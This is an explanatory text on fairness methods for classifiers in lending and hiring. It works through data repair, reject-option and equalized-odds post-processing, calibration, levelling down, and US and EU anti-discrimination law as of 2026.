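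*Capuchin* (2019) proposes a method of database repair that uses causal reasoning to decide which differences to remove. It defines fairness with a causal graph, which has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. The strictest standard, interventional fairness, requires that changing the protected attribute not change the distribution of outcomes, whatever values the other variables are held at. To meet this standard, it is enough that no path of arrows leads from the protected attribute to the outcome.

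*Capuchin* treats this as too strict for most practical purposes and adopts justifiable fairness instead. The user names some variables as admissible, which means they may legitimately pass on an effect of the protected attribute. If the lender lists income as admissible but not home district, an effect that runs from group to income to repayment can stay in the data, but one that runs through home district instead must be removed.

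This is more precise than closing the whole gap, and the repair uses the list of admissible variables without needing a complete causal model. But the result depends on which variables are listed, just as FairTest's results depend on the explanatory attributes, and a lender could list home district as admissible. Even interventional fairness does not, in general, guarantee that each individual is treated fairly.

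### When the classifier recreates the gap

Equal rates in the repaired data do not guarantee equal rates in the classifier's decisions. Suppose the lender trains a classifier on the reweighed records above, using income as the only input, so its scores average over both groups. Reweighing lowers the score for people with high incomes from 0.76 to 0.73 and raises the score for people with low incomes from 0.28 to 0.31. With a threshold of 0.50, the classifier still approves everyone with a high income and nobody else, which is 67% of A and 25% of B, as before.

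Relabelling does no better. The 48 defaulters in B nearest the boundary include all 24 with high incomes, and the 48 repayers in A nearest the boundary all have low incomes. Changing their labels makes income look even more important, with scores of 0.81 and 0.23.

Calmon and colleagues explain the problem in general terms. If a model can't see the group, a group's average score depends on how its members' inputs are distributed, as well as on the repaired labels:

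average score of group = Σ P(positive | inputs) × P(inputs | group)

The sum covers every combination of inputs. The averages can differ when the groups have different inputs, even if the repaired labels are balanced. Balance in the data carries over to the averages if knowing the group adds no information about the repaired label once the repaired inputs are known. Calmon and colleagues show how to add this condition as a requirement, but it makes the optimisation much harder.

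They also show that the balance approximately carries over to the model's probabilities if the model uses group membership as an input and reproduces the repaired probabilities well. Applying a threshold to those probabilities can undo the balance. In the income example, a classifier that used group membership would give average scores of 0.54 to A and 0.50 to B, but at a threshold of 0.50 it would still approve only people with high incomes, so the approval rates would remain 67% and 25%.

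Reweighing works far better when the bias is in the labels. In the earlier example with home districts, a classifier trained on the loan officers' biased decisions widened their 20-point gap to 60 points. Reweighing brings the approval rate in the training data to 40% in each district, so the classifier gives every applicant a score of 0.40 and the gap disappears. The officers had given applicants with the same inputs different labels because of their group, and the weights cancel out that difference, which was absent in the income example.

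Real datasets usually fall between these extremes. In Kamiran and Calders' census experiment, changing the training data removed most of the gap, even though the labels were actual incomes and the other columns still revealed a good deal about sex. Engineers can't tell in advance how much of the gap will remain, so they have to measure it in the trained classifier's decisions on untouched records.

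### When the original labels are true

Relabelling makes the most sense when the labels record past decisions that may have been unfair. The course text *Pre-processing Algorithms* describes it as an attempt to mitigate historical bias. If loan officers wrongly refused 48 people from B, changing those refusals to approvals corrects the record, provided that the method relabels those same 48 people. However, it only relabels the people ranked closest to the boundary, and the ranking comes from a model trained on the same biased decisions.

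Repayment, by contrast, is something that happened, so changing 48 of B's defaulters to repayers and 48 of A's repayers to defaulters puts false labels into the training data. If a classifier reproduced the repaired labels perfectly, the lender would make loans to 48 people in B who would default and refuse 48 people in A who would have repaid. The refusals are an example of levelling down, closing a gap by making the better-treated group worse off. The extra loans may not help B much if they leave people with debts they can't pay.

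Reweighing adds no false entries to the data, but it similarly distorts the groups' repayment rates. It trains the classifier as if 52% of group B would repay, when only 40% actually would. A lender that used the resulting scores to estimate its losses would misestimate them for both groups.

It is not always clear whether a label is true. In the COMPAS data, Calmon and colleagues' method changed the labels of about a third of the Black men recorded as reoffending. If police were more likely to catch Black men who reoffended than white men who did, some adjustment would make the comparison fairer. But the method adjusted the labels enough to meet a target for equality, without any evidence of how biased the records were.

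Kamiran and Calders recognise both situations. They judge their methods by accuracy on the original labels, because any other standard would require assumptions about which labels are wrong. They also argue that true labels do not make discrimination acceptable. In their example, a bank can't observe whether an applicant's family would help with repayments after a job loss, so it uses ethnicity as a substitute. This may make its predictions more accurate, but it still treats people unfavourably because of their ethnicity, which is illegal. Repairing the data here means accepting some loss of accuracy for equal treatment. The bank should make that choice openly and keep an unaltered copy of the records so that it can measure the loss.

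## Modify the outputs

Repairing the training data can leave a large gap between groups in the classifier's decisions, so some methods adjust the decisions themselves. Output modification, also called post-processing, doesn't require retraining the model or knowing how it works, so the lender can use it to correct a model bought from another company. However, most of these methods require knowing each applicant's group when the decision is made.

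### Reverse the closest decisions

Faisal Kamiran, Asim Karim and Xiangliang Zhang introduced reject-option classification in 2012, naming it after an older technique in which a classifier declines to label ambiguous cases. In their method, the engineer sets a band around the threshold, where the model's predictions are least certain. The lender approves everyone in the band from the protected group, refuses everyone in it from the comparison group, and leaves decisions outside the band unchanged.

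Suppose the hypothetical lender has ten applicants and a threshold of 0.50.

| Group | Score | No band | Band 0.45–0.55 | Band 0.40–0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | approve | approve | approve |
| A | 0.74 | approve | approve | approve |
| A | 0.58 | approve | approve | refuse |
| A | 0.53 | approve | refuse | refuse |
| A | 0.35 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| B | 0.82 | approve | approve | approve |
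| B | 0.56 | approve | approve | approve |
| B | 0.47 | refuse | approve | approve |
| B | 0.42 | refuse | refuse | approve |
| B | 0.21 | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Without a band, the lender approves four people from A and two from B. The narrower band reverses two decisions and gives both groups a selection rate of 60%. The wider band overcorrects, with rates of 40% in A and 80% in B. Staying close to the threshold limits the lender's losses. If the scores are accurate, replacing the applicant at 0.53 with the one at 0.47 reduces the expected number of good loans by only 0.06.

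The narrower band has the same effect as a threshold of 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) describes the method as setting a threshold for each group, as close to 0.5 as equal selection rates allow. Software can search for the band. By default, *RejectOptionClassification* in the open-source fairness toolkit AIF360 searches 100 thresholds and 50 band widths for a gap in selection rates of no more than 5 percentage points.

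Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, justify the band with a simple model of prejudice. A decision maker first judges each applicant on merit, then adds a fixed amount for the favoured group or subtracts it for the other. A bias of 0.05 would raise a favoured applicant's score from 0.48 to 0.53 and lower another applicant's from 0.52 to 0.47, changing both decisions, but it would not change the decisions for applicants at 0.90 or 0.20. If the lender's model had learned this bias from the lender's loan officers, the band would undo it. But if the model accurately predicts repayment, a score of 0.53 means a 53% chance of repaying, and there is no bias to undo.

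When a legitimate factor explains part of a gap, Kamiran and colleagues estimate that part by going through each category of the factor:

explained gap = Σ (share of A in category − share of B in category) × average approval rate in category

In the earlier example where repayment depended only on income, two-thirds of A and a quarter of B had high incomes. If the lender approved people at the rates they repaid, 76% for high incomes and 28% for low ones, the explained gap would be 0.417 × 0.76 − 0.417 × 0.28, or 20 points. Income would then explain the whole gap, so there would be nothing to correct.

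### Equalize the error rates

The reject option usually targets selection rates. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) changes some decisions at random to equalize error rates.

The method is easiest to follow on a graph with the false-positive rate along the bottom and the true-positive rate up the side. In the example with 1,000 applicants, the classifier puts group A at (20%, 90%) and group B at (10%, 70%). Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point.

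If the lender has only the classifier's yes-or-no decisions and each applicant's group, it can keep A's decisions as they are. It can also refuse everyone in A, which moves the group to (0%, 0%), approve everyone, which moves it to (100%, 100%), or reverse every decision, which moves it to (80%, 10%). By choosing among these four options at random for each applicant, the lender can reach any point inside the four-sided figure with those corners, but no point outside it. Group B has its own figure, with corners at (0%, 0%), (10%, 70%), (100%, 100%) and (90%, 30%). The common point must lie inside both figures.

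Better points are higher and further left. A's upper-left edge runs from (0%, 0%) to (20%, 90%), and the lender moves along it by refusing some of A's approvals at random. B's upper edge runs from (10%, 70%) to (100%, 100%), and the lender moves along it by approving some of B's refusals. If k is the share of A's approvals that stand and q is the share of B's refusals that become approvals, the edges cross where

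0.20k = 0.10 + 0.90q and 0.90k = 0.70 + 0.30q

The solution is k = 0.8 and q = 1/15. The lender therefore refuses 20% of the people it would have approved in group A and approves one in fifteen of those it would have refused in group B. Both groups then have a true-positive rate of 72% and a false-positive rate of 16%.

A computer can find the same answer with a linear programme, which minimises a sum of unknowns, each multiplied by a fixed number, under constraints of the same form. The four unknowns are the probabilities of approval. Let a₁ be the probability for people in A whom the classifier approved and a₀ the probability for those it refused, with b₁ and b₀ for group B. The programme minimises the expected number of wrong decisions, subject to:

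- equal true-positive rates: 0.9a₁ + 0.1a₀ = 0.7b₁ + 0.3b₀
- equal false-positive rates: 0.2a₁ + 0.8a₀ = 0.1b₁ + 0.9b₀
- all four probabilities between 0 and 1

The programme returns a₁ = 0.8, a₀ = 0, b₁ = 1 and b₀ = 1/15. It requires only the eight counts in the lender's original table, so an outside auditor could calculate the correction without seeing anyone's file. No other rule that uses only the classifier's decision and the group can satisfy equalized odds with fewer expected errors.

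The result is still poor. Expected approvals of A's good borrowers fall from 324 to 259.2, while B's rise from 112 to 115.2. B also gets 14.4 more loans that will end in default. Accuracy falls from 84.4% to 77.8% overall, from 86% to 76.8% in A, and from 82% to 79.2% in B. Precision stays at 87.1% in A, because random refusals remove repayers and defaulters in the same proportion. In B it drops from 82.4% to 75.0%, so the gap more than doubles, consistent with the conflict between the two measures.

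The best common point also depends on the cost of mistakes. After the correction, the lender expects 374.4 good loans and 76.8 bad ones, or about 4.9 good loans for each bad one. If a default cost more than 4.9 times what a good loan earned, the cheapest way to satisfy equalized odds would be to refuse every applicant.

### Use the full scores

Much of this loss comes from working with only yes-or-no decisions. The lender refuses the strongest applicants from A as often as the weakest approved ones, because it can't tell them apart. With the original scores, it can change decisions only for people near the threshold.

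Suppose the lender's scores are calibrated and its threshold is 0.50. In A, 30 of the approved applicants scored 0.60, so 18 of them would repay. In B, 60 of the refused applicants scored 0.40, so 24 of them would repay. Everyone else scored at least 0.70 or at most 0.30. If the lender raises A's threshold to 0.70 and lowers B's to 0.40, it approves 306 of A's 360 repayers and 136 of B's 160, which is 85% of each. This satisfies equal opportunity without any random decisions.

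Equalized odds is harder to satisfy. As the lender varies a group's threshold, the true-positive and false-positive rates trace a curve on the graph, and the groups' curves may not meet anywhere useful. The lender must then pick a point on or below both curves. It can reach a point below a group's curve by using two thresholds: it approves everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one and decides at random in between. In the example, the best common point is on B's curve, at a true-positive rate of 85% and a false-positive rate of 25%. Both rates are worse for group A, which started at 90% and 20%.

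| Rule | A's repayers approved | B's repayers approved | A's defaulters approved | B's defaulters approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 324 | 112 | 48 | 24 | 84.4% |
| Equalized odds, decisions only | 259.2 | 115.2 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 77.8% |
| Equalized odds, full scores | 306 | 136 | 60 | 60 | 80.2% |
| Equal opportunity, decisions only | 252 | 112 | 37.3 | 24 | 78.3% |
| Equal opportunity, full scores | 306 | 136 | 36 | 60 | 82.6% |

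Hardt and colleagues compared these criteria on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. They simulated a lender that breaks even on people with an 82% chance of keeping up payments on all their accounts, so a default costs the lender about 4.6 times what it earns from a good customer. The lender earned the most when it used the most profitable threshold for each race. Using a single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of that maximum, but creditworthy Black applicants found it much harder to get loans than creditworthy white or Asian applicants. Satisfying equal opportunity earned 92.8% of the maximum, equalized odds 80.2% and statistical parity 69.8%.

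Equalized odds cost the lender so much because the scores predicted default better for white people than for the other groups, and the lender couldn't use that extra accuracy. It had to classify everyone as poorly as it classified the group that was hardest to predict, and it became slightly more cautious about lending to creditworthy people of every race. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) makes the general point that performance after this kind of correction is no better than in the worst-served group, and often worse.

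Hardt and colleagues prove that if the original score is the best possible prediction from the available inputs, adjusting it afterwards gives the best possible classifier that satisfies equalized odds. If the score is close to the best, so is the corrected classifier. Suppose that at every threshold, the score's error rates in each group are within one percentage point of the ideal score's. If the worst mistake has a loss of 1, the corrected classifier's average loss is then at most 0.028 above the optimum. But the optimum may itself have a high loss, and the guarantee doesn't cover weak scores. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) cites work showing that post-processing can be suboptimal under some conditions.

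*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) describes a later method that searches among the pairs of error rates each group can reach, instead of searching for thresholds. The method also relies on randomised thresholds, which make the points under each group's curve reachable.

### Levelling down

The equalized-odds correction of the yes-or-no decisions denies loans to about 65 good borrowers in A who had been approved and gives loans to about three in B. If the lender has only those decisions, the most accurate way to achieve equal opportunity is to refuse two-ninths of A's approvals at random and leave B's decisions unchanged. This closes the gap by denying loans to 72 good borrowers in A, without benefiting anyone in B, the protected group.

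Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, a term they also use when a method makes every group worse off. Their concern is losses that are not needed to help the disadvantaged group. They trace the problem to the usual instructions to remove the gap and otherwise keep as much accuracy as possible. Without scores, the lender would have to approve two-thirds of the people it refused in B to raise B's true-positive rate to 90%, adding 32 repayers and 144 defaulters. Refusing people in A causes fewer errors, so the optimiser refuses them instead.

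They object that, in medicine, a correct answer is valuable to each patient whatever happens to anyone else. If a screening programme found 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another, equalizing at 72% would miss 18 more of every 100 cancers in the first group to find two more of every 100 in the second. They also argue that levelling down fails to show equal concern for the people affected, can stigmatise groups and weaken solidarity, and wastes a chance to improve the position of disadvantaged people. Levelling down has little support in theories of justice that give priority to the worst off or try to bring everyone up to an adequate level.

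The objection is weaker where a benefit is scarce. If the lender has money for only 508 loans, every approval in A uses money that could go to B, so approving more people in B means approving fewer in A. But the correction in the example makes 74.4 fewer loans in A and only 17.6 more in B, so most of the loans taken from A do not go to B.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rate constraints, which set a floor for every group instead of requiring equal rates. With full scores and a floor of 85% for the true-positive rate, the lender would lower B's threshold to 0.40 and leave A's unchanged. B would gain 24 good loans, A would lose none, and accuracy would be 83.2%, higher than under equal opportunity. A gap of 5 points would remain. The lender would also make 36 more loans that end in default, which costs it money and may hurt the borrowers. Somebody also has to choose the floor, a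 decision that isn't needed when rates must be equal.

A better model can reduce the conflict. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that many models often predict almost equally well while relying on different inputs. A developer can therefore look for one that has a smaller gap and loses little or no accuracy, although the available data may not allow any model to close the gap completely.

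Better data on the worse-served group can help more than correcting the outputs. If new information brought B's error rates to A's level, the lender would approve 144 of B's repayers instead of 112, overall accuracy would rise to 85.2%, and A would lose nothing. Hardt and colleagues recommend their own correction only when investing in better features and more data is no longer an option. They also see the correction as an incentive to invest, since it shifts the burden of poor prediction from the badly predicted group to the lender. This is persuasive for equal opportunity, where the lender bears most of the burden, but less so for equalized odds, where the creditworthy people it refuses at random bear part of it too.

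### Keep the scores calibrated

Separate thresholds change the decisions but not the scores. In some settings, such as sentencing, a person reads the score and then decides, so the correction has to change the score without making it misleading. Pleiss and colleagues looked for corrections that keep scores calibrated within each group. Calibration is compatible with only one equal-error requirement at a time, such as equal false-negative rates or an equal weighted sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates.

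They define the error rates for scores instead of decisions. The generalised false-negative rate is the average of 1 − score among people who would repay, and the generalised false-positive rate is the average score among people who would default. For a base rate of p, the earlier equation for calibrated scores ties the two together:

false-negative rate = (1 − p)/p × false-positive rate

Suppose a calibrated score averages 0.80 among A's repayers and 0.65 among B's. The false-negative rates are then 0.20 and 0.35. The lender has no better score for B, so it has to make A's worse. One way to do this without losing calibration is to give some members of A, chosen at random, their group's base rate of 0.60 as a score. It is calibrated because 60% of randomly chosen members of A would repay. If everyone in A had this score, the false-negative rate would be 0.40, so the share of people whose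 scores the lender has to replace is

(0.35 − 0.20) / (0.40 − 0.20) = 75%

Three-quarters of group A would lose their individual scores. A's false-positive rate would rise from 0.30 to 0.525, compared with 0.23 in B, so the gap in false-positive rates would grow from 7 points to 29. If B's false-negative rate had been above 0.40, the method could not have made A's false-negative rate match it.

Pleiss and colleagues prove that when both groups have the best calibrated scores available, no other method can meet the same requirements with lower error rates. They still call the method "fundamentally unsatisfactory", because few practitioners would accept discarding information about a patient or defendant at random. They advise choosing either calibration or equal error rates in most practical cases. That seems right, since even the best compromise in this example discards most of what the lender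 knows about A.

*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) adds that neither group has a reason to prefer such a correction, because B's scores stay the same and A's become less accurate. This is pure levelling down, and a badly chosen optimisation is not always the cause. If the lender insists on both calibration and equal false-negative rates and cannot improve B's scores, it has to make A's less accurate.

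### Corrections that do not need the group

Counterfactual averaging, unlike all the methods so far, does not require the applicant's group at the moment of decision. *CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) runs the model twice for each person, once with the group set to A and once set to B, and averages the two scores. If an applicant would score 0.56 as a member of A and 0.46 as a member of B, the final score is 0.51 whichever group the applicant belongs to. Each person's score moves by half the difference between the two runs, so the method changes little when the model makes little direct use of the group.

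The model must have the protected attribute as an input, so the developer needs group data for training even though the lender doesn't need it later. The method also handles only two groups. It can't remove the influence of proxies, because it leaves income, district and every other input unchanged. Arévalo and Oliva prove that it produces equal average scores if the other inputs are unrelated to group, which they rarely are in real data.

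Their claim about error rates is too strong. They state that, among people with the same outcome, the remaining gap between groups is at most half the average difference between the two runs. The lender's classifier based on home district is a counterexample. Changing the group never changes its scores, so the claimed limit is zero. Yet among people whom the loan officers had approved, the average score was 0.44 in the comparison group and 0.36 in the protected group.

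Arévalo and Oliva tested the method on three datasets with three types of model. These are the results on the US census data, with sex as the protected attribute.

| Model | Selection gap before | After averaging | Accuracy before | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 18.7 points | 11.6 points | 84.6% | 84.3% |
| Random forest | 19.3 points | 18.4 points | 84.1% | 84.5% |
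| Gradient boosting | 18.5 points | 16.5 points | 86.9% | 86.8% |

Averaging barely helped the random forest, probably because other inputs, such as marital status, carry much of the same information. On the COMPAS data, with race as the protected attribute, the gap for logistic regression fell from 23.6 to 16.3 points with almost no loss of accuracy. On the German credit data, with age as the protected attribute, it fell from 10.7 to 5.1 points.

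The reject option cut the census gap for logistic regression much further, to 4.6 points, but lowered accuracy to 78.4%. It also reversed the gap in error rates, from 9.6 points in one direction to 10.5 in the other. A lender that wants to remove only the direct use of sex might accept the smaller improvement from averaging, but one that has to bring selection rates close together would need a stronger method.

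A group-blind model can close the gap completely, but only by acting through proxies. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, study methods that use the protected attribute in training but produce a model that doesn't take it as an input. When other inputs partly reveal the group, these methods indirectly treat people differently by group, and they also discriminate within groups. In the lender's city, 80% of the protected group lives in the north, so a group-blind model could raise the group's approval rate by favouring northerners. That would help the comparison group's northern minority but not protected applicants in the south. The paper also finds that, for the same reduction in the gap, such methods generally lose more accuracy than methods that use the group openly.

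### When similar people get different decisions

In the table of ten applicants, group thresholds conflict with individual fairness, because the narrower band refuses someone from A who scored 0.53 and approves someone from B who scored 0.47. Benítez-Peña and colleagues show that this conflict extends beyond any one method. If the original scores differ between groups, the smallest adjustment that makes them independent of group has to depend on group, so it separates people the model had rated equally. Enforcing consistency between similar people has the opposite drawback, since it can preserve the whole gap between groups.

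Whether this is unfair depends on why the scores differ, and the correction can't show why. Hardt and colleagues prove this with two cases. In the first, a score combines a person's own record with a bonus for belonging to a group. The correction removes the bonus, and few people would object. In the second, the score is simply wealth, which directly determines the chance of repayment but is distributed unequally between groups. The correction then adds an adjustment for group. The scores, outcomes and group memberships have the same statistical pattern in both cases, so the correction is the same. Telling the cases apart requires knowing how the inputs produce the outcome.

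Random decisions raise a different concern, because two people from the same group with identical records can get different answers. *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (2018) notes that the equalized-odds correction selects whose decision to change by "a random draw". A defender could reply that the two people had the same chance. One well-known definition of individual fairness requires only that similar people face similar probabilities, and the correction meets it within a group. It does not meet it between groups, since an applicant whom the classifier approves has an 80% chance of a loan in group A but is certain to get one in group B.

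An equal chance would also be little comfort to a creditworthy applicant, whom the lender would have to tell that the model had approved the loan and a random number had then cancelled it. Applicants could also reapply. Someone in A with an 80% chance of approval would have a 96% chance of at least one approval in two attempts, and a refused applicant in B would have about a 50% chance in ten. To stop repeat applications from undoing the correction, the lender would have to draw once for each person and keep the result.

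A lender that has the scores can defend two fixed thresholds, one for each group, more easily than a lottery, because they change only close decisions and the same application always gets the same result. The thresholds satisfy equal opportunity but usually not equalized odds, which is stricter, so a lender that requires equalized odds will generally have to randomize some decisions.

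## Check whether the law allows decisions adjusted by group

In the lending example, the lender could satisfy equal opportunity by approving group A at a score of 0.70 and group B at 0.40. An applicant from A who scored 0.60 would be refused a loan that an applicant from B with the same score would get. If A and B are racial groups, this is disparate treatment. A single threshold avoids this, but the gap it leaves between the groups may count as disparate impact where the law recognises such claims.

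The legal risk depends largely on when a technique uses the protected attribute.

| When the technique needs a person's group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Only in testing | comparing selection or error rates, running FairTest, choosing between finished models |
| In training, but not for decisions | relabelling, reweighing |
| At each decision | input repair, the reject option, separate thresholds, random changes to equalize error rates |

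Testing is usually the safest method legally because it changes no decisions. Counterfactual averaging is hard to classify legally because it scores every applicant as a member of each group, without using the group they actually belong to.

### Employment tests in the United States

In the 1980s, many US state employment offices gave job seekers a federal aptitude test and reported each score as a percentile within the person's own racial group. Congress banned this practice, known as race-norming, in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Employers may not adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban does not cover age or disability.

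Input repair works much like race-norming. In the earlier table of credit scores, full repair changes both a 660 in group A and a 600 in group B to 630, because each ranks second from the bottom in its own group. An employer that did this to hiring test scores by race would be altering the results by race, and one that set a separate threshold for each race would be using different cutoffs.

The law is less clear on reweighing, because the resulting model applies one formula and one cutoff to everybody. A rejected candidate could still argue that the employer altered the results by race before anyone applied. Lawyers can also dispute whether a score based on a résumé counts as a "test".

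The Supreme Court limited what employers can do about unequal results in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave 118 firefighters promotion exams. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black and 37.5% of Hispanic candidates. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. A group of white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued for disparate treatment and won.

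The Court held that an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Pass rates that clearly failed the four-fifths rule were not enough, because the city lacked strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that it had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative. The Court also said that, before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it to be fair to everyone.

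This makes timing important. A developer who compares several models before release and picks one with a smaller gap can plausibly call that choice part of the design. An employer that rescores candidates after seeing who failed is much closer to New Haven's position.

### Lending in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. It has no equivalent of the 1991 ban on adjusting test scores, but its general prohibition covers separate thresholds by race or sex. A statistically sound scoring system may, however, use age, as long as it does not count old age against an applicant.

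From 1977, federal regulations also recognised disparate impact in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reversed this in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July 2026. The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the Act. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under statutes that refer to consequences, such as the Fair Housing Act, which bans acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no such phrase.

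Opponents pointed to a 1976 Senate report saying that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. They also noted that the Supreme Court had accepted disparate-impact claims under another section of the Fair Housing Act that does not mention effects. The CFPB replied that an exemption near that section would be pointless unless the section covered disparate impact, and that the credit statute has no comparable exemption.

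The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims over credit decisions. Two federal appeals courts have found that it does, and two others have assumed so without deciding. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the new reading (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). The Senate report is unusually direct, so the CFPB could well lose in a court that gives weight to legislative history.

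The CFPB is also concerned, on constitutional grounds, that lenders will start balancing their decisions by race to avoid disparate-impact claims. It quotes Justice Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*, in which he described disparate-impact law as putting a "racial thumb on the scales". Critics of the rule replied that lending is not zero-sum, and that lenders can avoid such claims without preferring anyone by race.

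The most important change for developers may be a new official comment on proxies. Neutral criteria are still unlawful if they act as proxies for protected characteristics and the lender intends them to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. This could cover corrections meant to help a protected group. For example, if the lender trained a group-blind model to favour northerners in order to help B, a court could treat home district as an unlawful proxy.

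The legality of testing is also uncertain. Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking about race or sex, with exceptions that include home loans. Many lenders therefore have to estimate group membership from other data. Some asked the CFPB to confirm that they could do this to check their own compliance. The CFPB did not prohibit the practice, but it declined to confirm that it was allowed, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

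The Act also permits special purpose credit programmes for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. Under the earlier regulation, a company with a suitable written plan could limit such a programme to a protected group. This was the closest thing in US lending law to authorising a lower threshold for group B. The new rule restricts these programmes. According to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, the CFPB was concerned that for-profit programmes based on race, colour, national origin or sex may violate equal protection.

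### Disparate-impact enforcement in December 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact rules. An April 2025 executive order made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement before the new rule took effect, as the law firm Venable noted in *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

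Other agencies followed the same policy. In June 2026 the Transportation Department announced it was rescinding part of its civil rights regulations, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission had stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims by August, as Berry reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). The health department has also issued a final rule removing disparate impact from its regulations on recipients of federal money, according to KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).

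None of this repeals the underlying statutes, and private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in the same 1991 Act that banned race-norming, and the Supreme Court recognised it in housing law in 2015. Mondaq advises lenders to keep analysing disparate impact because they remain liable under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and under many state laws.

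The courts may also overturn the lending rule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups challenged it in federal court on 29 October 2026. This was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

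Laws that explicitly require testing for bias are less common than laws that ban discrimination. Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, employers may use certain automated hiring and promotion tools only if an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. The audit compares selection rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined. The employer must publish a summary, but the law sets no minimum ratio between groups' selection rates and does not authorise adjusting scores by group. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. The law gives employers a strong reason to test for bias but does not explicitly require it.

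### Sensitive data in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally bars organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so a lender can test for bias by either under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but it needs an exception to test by ethnicity.

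The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, originally made such an exception only for providers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. Providers are the organisations that develop a system or have it developed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with Article 4a, which also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

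Article 4a allows the use of special-category data only when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The organisation must also meet these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
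- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that is sooner.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

In a joint opinion of January 2026, data-protection authorities had recommended a clearly defined scope and strong safeguards, according to the National Law Review's summary.

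Read literally, the ban on access by other parties prevents a lender from giving the records to an outside auditor. The deletion rule means that a lender that wants to repeat the test a year later may have to collect the data again. The rule is also hard to reconcile with separate thresholds for each group, because the lender must know every new applicant's group for as long as it uses the thresholds.

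Organisations can already use this exception, but the duty to check high-risk systems for bias applies only from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for systems covered by EU product-safety laws. Systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Article 4a extended the exception to users and other systems, but does not itself require bias testing in those cases. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process on 1 July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

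Even where the law allows an organisation to use the data, it may prohibit treating people differently by group. EU directives prohibit direct discrimination by ethnicity or sex in services such as lending, although they let member states adopt "positive action" to compensate for disadvantage. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted such exceptions narrowly. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to less qualified candidates of the under-represented sex. In *Test-Achats* (2011), it struck down an exemption that let insurers set different prices for men and women on statistical grounds. Both rulings would make separate thresholds difficult to defend, although neither case concerned a correction for bias.

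### Could causal methods reconcile the two?

Xiang warns in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (2021) that US law may end up permitting biased algorithms while prohibiting the methods designed to correct them. Most of these methods use protected attributes or proxies, but US discrimination law strongly favors decisions that ignore them. In 2019, for example, the US housing department proposed to shield algorithms from disparate-impact claims if they avoided protected attributes and close proxies. The department later dropped the proposal, which would have rewarded deleting these inputs even though this does little to remove bias. Xiang also reports that fear of liability discourages companies from measuring bias.

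Xiang proposes causation as the common ground. US statutes prohibit decisions made "because of" a protected attribute, and the Supreme Court's 2015 housing decision required "robust causality" between a policy and an unequal outcome. A court could therefore ask whether a correction uses race to cancel an effect of race or to add one.

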